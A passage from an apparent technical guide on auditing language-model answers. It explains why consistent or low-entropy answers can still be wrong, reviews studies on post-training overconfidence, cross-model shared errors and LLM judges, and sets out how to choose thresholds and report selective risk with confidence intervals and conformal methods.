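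For an audit, the broader definition is safer because any false answer can harm users. The narrow definition almost guarantees that an instability signal will look good, because it excludes the errors the signal can't detect. Flouro and Chadwick warn that consistency should always be reported with accuracy. In their test, the original model gave several answers when asked for the largest planet, including Jupiter. The compressed model was more consistent, but its most common answer was the sun.

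## Answers that are stable and wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of whether a model that gives the same answer fifty times out of fifty is correct. It analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants collected in a graduate computer science course from three OpenAI models of April 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

### Near-unanimous answers to hard questions

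Each participant compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without a prompt to reason step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, and half from AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be correct when the agreement rate (the share of the 50 answers that matched it) was high.

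The rank correlation was positive in every combination of set-up and dataset but never strong, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for mini on AIME. Agreement is probably more informative on AIME because a model guessing among a thousand possible numbers will seldom repeat one.

The table gives the GPQA results, with an answer counted as wrong if the most common of the 50 was wrong.

| Model | Wrong, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
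|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

If a company accepted GPT-4.1's answers only when agreement was at least 80%, it would discard almost a quarter of them, and the error rate would fall from 52% to 48% (95% interval 40% to 56%). For mini with step-by-step prompting, the same rule lowers the error rate from 42% to 28%, which is still high for answers the company has decided to trust.

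GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models but no more accurate than mini. Its agreement rates were so often close to 100% that they were of little use for ranking questions.

Some companies use agreement to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model. When Ding simulated this, 30% to 36% of the answers were right, compared with 40% when mini answered every question, because the hard questions went to a model that was no better at them. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping as soon as the answers settled took 60% fewer samples and left the error rate unchanged.

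### What the fifty answers agree on

On a multiple-choice test, a model may keep choosing the same letter even when reordering the options puts a different answer there. To test this, Ding ran mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also avoided the letter D, choosing it about 15% of the time regardless of which option it labeled.

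Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, which is harder to explain. The correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a preference for certain letters should have lowered accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. The drop could be chance, since the intervals overlap, or a mistake in remapping the answer key, in which case the 35% would also be too low. Either way, an engineer can shuffle the options before each sample so that the agreement rate measures agreement on content.

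Many confident errors recurred when other participants ran the same question. GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement for at least one participant on 50% of the GPQA questions, and for every participant who tried the question on 28% (unrelated to the 28% in the table). "Every participant" often means two or three people, because each combination of set-up and question had an average of 2.5 participants. Fifty samples already estimate a model's probabilities quite well, so a second participant mainly tests whether a differently worded prompt changes the answer, and for many of these questions it didn't.

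The participants had not recorded exactly which model versions they used. In May 2026, Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini with logged versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples each. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent without being more accurate. The correlation between agreement and correctness was also lower again for GPT-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but the sample was too small to confirm that difference.

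The audit has other limits. The participants may have shared code, some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and Ding chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier results. The audit covers no open-ended writing or OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, and GPT-4.1 is no longer among the strongest models. The 48% therefore describes one old model on one very hard test, but that is enough to refute any general rule that answers with 80% agreement are safe.

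### How post-training may sharpen wrong answers

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer like an assistant, a step called post-training. Ding suspected that post-training makes models more consistent without making them more accurate, but did not test this.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers each. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many, between 560 and 2,061 each.

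Part of that increase occurs because post-trained models are confident in more of their answers, including right ones. The published counts imply that the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. This change is smaller, but it matters more for an audit, because a company that had tested the 0.95 threshold on a base model would badly underestimate the error rate after post-training.

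Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama-3.1-8B model through each stage of its post-training, using versions released by the developers of Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, preference optimization teaches it to favor one of two responses, and reinforcement learning, the last stage, rewards answers that a program can verify.

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
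|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| Preference optimization | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Their explanation centers on the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for the third row. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. The loss L and its slope are:

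L = −log σ(βΔ)

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a positive constant. The slope is negative for every value of Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no information about the subject. Huang and colleagues argue that the model then meets the objective by raising its leading token far above the rest. But the slope flattens quickly as the gap widens. At βΔ = 4, it is less than 4% as steep as at Δ = 0, so the formula alone does not show how far the gap will grow in a normal training run.

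The stress test gives better support. A Mistral model trained for ten passes over the same preference data made 1,630 confident errors after the first pass and 2,409 after the eighth. With a cap on the gap, it made 1,559 after the eighth pass, 35% fewer. The starting model already made 1,615, so the cap mostly prevented new confident errors and did little about existing ones.

Prompt format also affects the number of confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase after post-training to changes in the models' weights, but their counts don't clearly support this. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 637 with its chat format and 108 without it. The chat format also accounts for most of the increase in Qwen3-8B and about half in Mistral-7B. According to the published templates, the base models' prompts also included two worked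 examples that the post-trained models' prompts did not.

The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. The post-trained Mistral-7B makes 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another. Post-training lowers that model's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. But confident errors rise after post-training in every table, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any exact multiple.

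### Resampling answers that already look certain

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models and drew ten new answers to each question at temperature 0.7. The same false answer persisted for 68.4% of the errors from Mistral-7B and 72.3% of those from Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in at most about 7% of the new samples. At temperature 1, persistence fell to 44% and 50%.

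Agreement was barely better than guessing at separating 500 confident wrong answers from 500 confident right ones for each model, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Selecting confident answers makes this result likely. A four-token answer that passes the 0.95 filter has a probability of at least 0.81, and sampling at temperature 0.7 raises it further, so both right and wrong answers should usually repeat. If a company already filters answers by probability, resampling the ones that pass will add very little, and the company should not count the two checks as independent evidence.

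The exact values are less certain. According to the same table, agreement catches 95% of Qwen's errors with no false alarms, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. The agreement reported at temperature 1 (53% for Mistral and 58% for Qwen) is also well below the 81% that the filter implies for a four-token answer. Longer replies might explain the lower agreement, but not the AUROC discrepancy.

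One response to this failure is to examine how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens. If the leading token has probability 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 nats when one other token has the remaining 0.05 and 0.39 nats when fifty tokens have 0.001 each. Huang and colleagues call this measure final-layer entropy, but it is ordinary token entropy applied to confident answers, because the final layer produces the model's output probabilities. It had the highest AUROC of the detectors they compared, 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen.

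However, the improvement over simpler measures is tiny. The answer's mean token probability, which had already been used to select the answers, reached 0.661 and 0.723. Rejecting the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen, so more than a fifth of the remaining answers were still wrong. Rejecting the 20% with the lowest probability gave the same results to one decimal place.

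Access to the model's internals allows a stronger check. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Mistral models to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. From the middle layers onward, its AUROC was about 0.75 to 0.81 for the base model and a DPO-trained version. This suggests that the hidden states contain some information about correctness even when the output probabilities look certain. Like other trained detectors, though, the classifier needs graded answers to train on.

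### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

It is natural to assume that a stable error reflects a missing or false fact in the training data. Two 2025 studies found that models also make confident mistakes about facts they can state correctly. The first is Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and the second, larger one is Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*. Both used open Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the same basic procedure:

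1. Ask a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The model "knows" the answer if all six replies match the reference exactly.
2. Ask again with a different introduction, and keep the questions that the model now gets wrong under greedy decoding.
3. Measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy.
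4. For each measure, find the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both. Count the errors on the certain side.

In the first study, the new introduction was either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students that contained spelling mistakes. The second study added ordinary instructions, which a small group of annotators had rated as neutral. Harmless wording changed some answers. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

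In the second study, the models got 3% to 14% of known questions wrong after the change of introduction. High-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of these, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure, similar to the 10% to 40% in the first study. For the realistic prompts, multiplying the extremes gives high-certainty errors on roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions a model knows. These errors are uncommon, but a certainty threshold will not filter them out.

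These percentages do not measure the size of a separate class of error, because any imperfect signal leaves some mistakes on the wrong side of its best threshold. Comparing errors under different prompts gives better evidence for a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues did this with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When they measured certainty by token probability, Mistral's high-certainty errors on Natural Questions had an average similarity of 0.41 between two prompts, compared with 0.14 for random sets of errors of the same size. High-certainty errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions, although most occur under only one of the two prompts.

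An auditor should vary the wording as well as the seed, because six correct answers out of six under one prompt did not guarantee a correct answer under another. Six identical wrong answers presumably do not guarantee a wrong answer under another prompt either. Varying the wording would not have caught the errors that recurred across participants in Ding's audit, but it takes no more computation than resampling a single prompt.

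### Asking a second model

If a model repeats its own mistakes, another check is to ask a model from a different developer. This catches only mistakes that the two models don't share.

Simhi and colleagues took questions that both models in a pair knew and compared the ones each model got wrong under the changed prompts. They found little overlap, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.09 to 0.16. For example, if each model made 100 such errors and 20 were on the same questions, the similarity would be 20/180, or 0.11. The second model would then correctly answer 80 of the 100 questions the first got wrong.

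The errors were still not independent. If two models each missed 5% of the questions at random, the expected similarity would be about 0.03, or about 0.05 if they each missed 10%. The observed overlap is clearly higher, so some questions are hard for both models.

Ding found a much more worrying pattern on GPQA, where a Claude model and GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer when both missed a question. He ran ten samples per question on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and compared each model's majority answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 questions. The expected rate in the table comes from shuffling the wrong answers among the questions, which accounts for each model's preference for certain letters.

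| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (p = 0.07). Each model's samples also tended to agree strongly on these shared errors, so requiring high agreement within each model would not have removed them. GPT-4.1 chose the same option as each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, so at least a fifth of these shared answers were wrong.

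Some of these answers may be marked wrong because of errors in the test. All four models answered six of the 46 questions incorrectly, and on one of those six questions they all chose D when the key gave B. The models might share a misconception, or the key might be wrong, and their agreement isn't enough to tell which.

Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three Claude models, reaching 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions Ding gave it, but 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding treats this comparison as exploratory because he could not control the temperature and drew only ten samples per question.

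A second model is therefore useful for checking plain facts, provided it comes from a different developer. On difficult questions, however, two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A company that relies on agreement between models should grade a sample of the answers on which they agree, because it cannot otherwise measure how often they are wrong together.

### Citations, refusals and checks outside the model

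Low entropy has so far been a weak sign that an answer is right, but for citations it can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions. Half had known answers, and half invited the model to make something up, for example by asking about a person who never existed. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 over all the questions, but the relationship reversed when the models wrote citations.

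A made-up reference only has to follow a familiar pattern, such as a common surname, "et al." and a recent year, so each token is easy to predict. A real reference requires particular names and numbers, which the model may predict with less confidence. A company that flagged high-entropy citations would send real ones to its reviewers and let invented ones pass. Mason and Anand give no separate AUROC for citations, so the size of the reversal is unclear.

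A refusal such as "I have no record of that study" is the right response to a question about an invented study, but its wording is so routine that its entropy may be as low as that of a well-known fact. Entropy alone therefore can't distinguish an honest refusal from a factual claim, so software should label refusals before applying any entropy threshold.

When asked how confident they were, the models stated the highest confidence for plausible inventions. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

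Mason and Anand also prove that a reviewer who sees only a model's text can't always tell fact from invention. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model could write the same fluent summary whether or not the study exists. A reviewer without the resources to check sees the same evidence in both cases and has to treat them alike. Adding a second reviewer who sees only what the first one passes on doesn't help. The proof is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the reviewer lacks the resources to check, which is false for many citations.

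One proposed remedy is to export token entropy along with the text. Its proponents argue that, under standard training, a model's entropy can't change without also affecting its correctness. The Tülu 3 results count against this, because first-token entropy fell at every stage of post-training while the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 13%. Entropy adds useful information, but ordinary training can make it a less reliable indicator of correctness.

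Checking the claim against something outside the model is more dependable. For citations, Mason and Anand tested a lookup that searches for the cited source. With a budget to verify 30% of outputs, entropy alone raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, and adding the lookup raised it to 91.8%. The lookup added little because citations were a small part of the test. At a 10% budget, the combination did slightly worse than entropy alone, at 81.1% compared with 81.7%.

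A lookup can establish that a source exists, but someone still has to read the source to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Where an independent record exists, software can similarly compare an amount with the invoice, a date with the register, or a calculation with a calculator's result. The invoice or register could also be wrong, but its errors would not come from the model.

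### Graders with stable verdicts and changing reasons

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and the checking model can also be stable and wrong. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied this in two simulated human resources tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four judge setups repeatedly answered yes-or-no questions about whether a draft followed its instructions, and gave a reason each time.

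The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To measure how stable the reasons were, Shergadwala's software extracted the key part of each, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the equivalent parts. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. It was above 90% when the judge had to find a particular item in the text, 35% to 83% for matters such as tone, and as low as about 19% when the judge had to count words.

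Suppose a performance review is limited to 200 words. A judge might pass it in every run but report 155 words in one, 162 in another and 149 in a third. A text has only one word count, so if the most common count appears in 19% of the runs, at least 81% of the runs reported a wrong number. The verdict could still be right, since all three numbers are under the limit. But if the review has 198 or 203 words, a judge that can't count has no sound basis for passing or failing it, even if it gives the same verdict every time.

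These metrics measure stability, not correctness. The measure for reasons is also strict, because it treats 155 and 156 as different. That makes sense for a word count, but two differently worded reasons about tone may express the same judgment.

Shergadwala, of the business software company Workday, recommends using code to check every rule it can and language models only for questions of meaning. A few lines of code can count words or validate a file format correctly every time. For the remaining questions, a model judge's grades need to be compared with human grades, like those of any other model grader. An auditor should also check the judge's stated reasons against the text before citing them as evidence.

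## Setting a threshold and stating the error rate

A company that uses an instability signal has to decide which answers go straight to users and which go to a reviewer. The threshold it chooses determines both coverage and selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers). Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to use graded examples to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with a stated confidence. A simple version has six steps:

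1. **Define the use and the tolerable error.** Write down which questions the rule covers, what counts as wrong, and the highest acceptable error rate among answers that nobody reviews.
2. **Draw a representative sample.** Pick answers at random from real traffic, including ones the signal would flag. People should grade them without seeing the signal.
3. **Split the sample at random into two parts.** Keep related answers, such as those about one document, in the same part.
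4. **Choose the threshold on the first part.** Compute the selective risk at each candidate threshold and take the loosest one that leaves some margin below the tolerable error.
5. **Measure on the second part.** Apply that threshold once, and count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
6. **Report the counts with intervals** for both coverage and selective risk.

The second part is necessary because the threshold that looks best on the first part usually does so partly by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a rule that uses one calibration set. The rule computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then selects the largest threshold whose bound meets the target. However, each extra threshold tested adds another chance that one will pass by luck. For a single threshold, 59 accepted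 answers without an error show with 95% confidence that at most 5% are wrong. If an engineer tries twenty thresholds and divides the 5% risk of a false pass equally among them, each threshold needs 117 accepted answers without an error. Testing one threshold on fresh answers avoids this correction but requires setting aside graded answers for the test.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has already fixed its threshold and applies it to a test sample of 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The second column shows the same threshold on a harder workload, where 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

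| | 100 wrong | 300 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Right answers flagged | 135 | 105 |
| Answers accepted | 805 | 715 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 120 |
| Selective risk | 5.0% | 16.8% |

If π is the share of all answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers flagged, and f the share of right answers flagged, then:

selective risk = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

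The flag separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but its selective risk more than triples. A 5% error rate that a vendor quotes from an easy workload may therefore be accurate for that workload but far too low for a customer's harder one.

Even on the first workload, the sample doesn't show that the error rate is at most 5%. The company found 40 errors in 805 answers, which gives a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.7%. To be 95% confident of meeting a 5% limit, it would have had to find no more than 29 errors, which is why step 4 leaves a margin.

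c and f also change between workloads. A new subject may bring more stable errors, which lowers c, or more questions with several correct answers, which raises f. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted moderately, a single overall threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials.

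Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, with a stricter confidence level because several groups are tested at once. On a set of science questions, two of the models then had no violations in 500 trials, though Salem and colleagues note that a true violation rate of about 0.6% could also produce that result. The share of answers accepted also fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the method sometimes rejected every question.

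Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a lot of grading. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, one group needs at least 29 accepted answers, all graded correct. For a joint confidence of 95% across five groups, each group needs at least 44.

A company should therefore grade a new sample after any change of model, prompt or type of question. Salem and colleagues found that recalibration could restore their guarantees after a prompt change. Between samples, the company can watch for a rise in the share of flagged answers, which requires no further grading. In the example, the share rises from 19.5% to 28.5% on the harder workload. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because new stable errors would hardly affect it.

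### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people check 300 accepted answers against the facts and find no errors. By the binomial bound used earlier for matching answers, the error rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound applies to errors here because people checked the answers for factual accuracy. The table shows how many accepted answers a company must grade to support three limits on the error rate.

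| Errors found | To show at most 10% wrong | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company should choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps grading until the numbers look good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

Some common formulas for confidence intervals fail on samples with no errors. The Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed error rate. When the sample has no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recomputes the rate, gives the same result because every resample of 300 correct answers contains no errors.

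*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared interval methods in simulations and found these two the least accurate. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, did better. So did the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, though it tends to be a little too wide. All the two-sided intervals in the worked example are Wilson intervals.

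The 1% bound depends on a representative sample and accurate grading. Three hundred answers from the quiet first week of a pilot are weak evidence of the error rate in the busy season. If graders miss one error in five, regardless of type, the bound rises to 1.25%. Even a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 errors among 100,000 accepted answers.

### Answers that share a source

The bound also holds only if the 300 answers are independent. They may not be if they come from only 30 documents, with ten questions about each. A badly scanned contract could cause ten errors, so a sample that happens to miss such contracts would understate the error rate.

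*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling. If each cluster has m answers and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster, n answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

With 300 answers, ten per document and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective size is 81. A clean sample then supports a bound of about 3.6% instead of 1%. If errors within a document always occurred together, the effective size would be 30 and the bound 9.5%. The engineer can't estimate ρ from a clean sample because it contains no errors, so they have to use the full graded sample, including flagged answers, or assume a cautious value.

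Adjusting for clusters of related questions can greatly increase the standard error in real tests. Miller (2024) compared adjusted and unadjusted standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large, which makes the test about as informative as 1,034 independent questions. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10.

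Repeated answers to one question form a cluster too. Miller gives the variance of an average score over n questions with K answers each:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Raising K reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, even an unlimited number of answers per question would reduce the variance by only two-thirds. Collecting 50 answers to each of 20 questions therefore doesn't reduce the variance that comes from having only 20 questions.

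An engineer can use a cluster bootstrap to get an interval from clustered data. The software draws whole documents at random with replacement, keeps all of each document's answers, and recomputes coverage and selective risk. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap on 154 test cases built from 24 source tables, drawing tables instead of cases.

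*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, used each set of source papers in six comparisons. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models. In his audit of agreement rates, Ding resampled the 53 participants and then each participant's cases. This accounts for differences between participants but not fully for the questions they shared.

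Anglin found that such two-stage resampling was more accurate than a plain cluster bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few. Neither method works well with very few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, so an auditor should prefer many documents with few questions about each.

### Conformal risk control

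Some vendors may offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a measured error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to set a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit α. The method needs no assumption about how the model works or how good the signal is.

Let λ measure how strict the rule is, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on graded answer i. For example, the loss could be 1 if the rule accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The method takes the least strict rule that satisfies:

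(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. Adding it assumes the worst case for the next, ungraded answer. With 1,000 graded answers and a limit of 5%, the rule may accept up to 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%. The rule in the worked example accepts 40, so the method would allow a looser threshold.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next answer is at most α. This expectation averages over possible calibration samples as well as future answers, so one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with an expected loss above α. Salem and colleagues use the same name for a rule based on confidence bounds, which aims to keep the risk below the limit with a stated probability. An auditor should ask which guarantee a vendor means.

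The proof requires exchangeability, meaning the graded answers and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A shift in workload breaks this assumption. On the harder workload in the example, the rule accepts 120 wrong answers in 1,000, or 12%, which is above the 5% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the graded answers if the company knows how much more or less common each kind of question has become. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that the calibration sample could never have contained.

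In this example, the method controls accepted errors as a share of all answers, whereas selective risk is their share of accepted answers. The original proof requires a loss that never increases as the rule gets stricter, but selective risk can increase. Suppose five answers are ordered from lowest to highest entropy, and the second and fifth are wrong. As the rule accepts one, two, three, four and then all five answers, the selective risk is 0%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss both rises and falls as the rule gets stricter.

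Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to such cases by adding an allowance for how much the threshold depends on any single graded answer:

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when the software leaves out any one answer. With α at 5%, 1,000 graded answers and an average K of 5, the allowance β is about 1 percentage point. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that β has to be divided by coverage to bound selective risk. At 50% coverage, the bound is therefore 6.9%, not 6%. Angelopoulos's published bound on selective accuracy omits this division, so it is too optimistic at low coverage.

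Wang and colleagues also construct a case where choosing the largest threshold that passes on the calibration data breaches the target, even though all the data come from the same source. Their method uses separate samples to propose candidate thresholds, certify a safe starting point, loosen it by a limited amount and test the result. It accepted more answers than the starting point alone, but only slightly more when the safety margin was small.

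For most audits, the two-part procedure is easier to explain and check, and its interval applies directly to selective risk. It assumes a stable workload too. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach, tuning acceptance thresholds on a held-out set without claiming a conformal guarantee.

### Answer entropy as a rule for abstaining

In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule that accepts an answer only if five samples agree. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sampled the responses at temperature 0.7, and graded the most common answer. The prompts were 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions with a formal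 constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits.

| Five answers | Prompt-model pairs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree (entropy zero) | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

The rule has a coverage of 81.0% and raises accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%. It flags 60% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. The 40 errors it misses are stable errors.

If the 421 accepted pairs were independent, the 95% interval for selective risk would be 7.1% to 12.7%. But each prompt appears once for each of the four models, and several models probably fail on the same hard prompts. In the extreme case where the pairs carry only as much information as 130 independent ones, the interval is roughly 6% to 16%.

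Arana and colleagues tried different thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance. This matters less than usual because complete agreement is a natural rule to choose in advance. They also report that every threshold up to 0.5 gave the same result and conclude that the rule needs no careful tuning. The results were the same because, with five answers, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.5004 nats, for a 4–1 split. At a threshold of 0.6, the rule also accepts 4–1 splits, and accuracy drops to 84.2%.

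The AUROC was highest for the constraint prompts, at 0.963, compared with 0.680 for maths and 0.656 for multiple choice, but the signal is least useful there. A program first checked whether each output met the constraint, and the entropy measured disagreement among those results. The signal was therefore computed from the grades themselves, and a company with such a program could reject the failing outputs directly.

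In a follow-up experiment, asking the models to reason step by step when their answers disagreed raised accuracy to 92.3%. Asking them to do so for every prompt raised it to 100%. A score of 100% would mean that GPT-4o-mini, which had got 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, answered all 50 correctly. A grading error seems more likely, so both figures need an independent check.

### Tuned combinations of signals

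Different signals catch different errors, so a company with graded answers can combine the signals. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average of confidence scores and provide the method in a free toolkit called UQLM. Software can choose the weights that give the best AUROC and then set a threshold, or it can choose the weights and threshold together.

They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are both now old. Each question got 15 extra answers. They tuned on four-fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had been used for testing. For Gemini, the combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets.

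The threshold results are less impressive. Bouchard and Chauhan chose thresholds to maximize F1, an average of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the rule accepts). The last column gives the combination's selective risk, which is one minus precision.

| Dataset (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | F1, best single score | F1, combination | Selective risk, combination |
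|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 | 45% |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 41% |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9% |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.49 | 59% |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.88 | 17% |

The combination beat the best single score only on GSM8K. This is a demanding comparison, because which score was best varied by dataset and a company wouldn't know in advance which to pick. The combination is therefore a reasonable default, but any gain over a well-chosen single score is likely to be small.

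The last column is more important for an audit. A threshold that maximizes F1 can still accept more wrong answers than right ones, as it did on PopQA, because F1 doesn't depend on how much error is tolerable. A company can use Bouchard and Chauhan's weights but should set the threshold by selective risk. It then needs one set of graded answers for tuning and another for testing.

### Wording the finding

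For the invented example, an auditor could justify this statement:

In June 2026, the auditor randomly selected 1,000 of the assistant's answers to billing questions, one per customer. Two reviewers graded them against the billing records without seeing the entropy scores. The company had already set its entropy threshold using a separate sample. Of the 1,000 answers, 805 passed the threshold (80.5%, 95% interval 78% to 83%), and 40 of those were wrong (5.0%, interval 3.7% to 6.7%). This sample does not establish that the error rate is below the company's limit of 5%. The result applies to the model version, prompt and mix of questions in use in June.

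This version overstates the same evidence:

> Entropy monitoring guarantees that 95% of the assistant's answers are correct.

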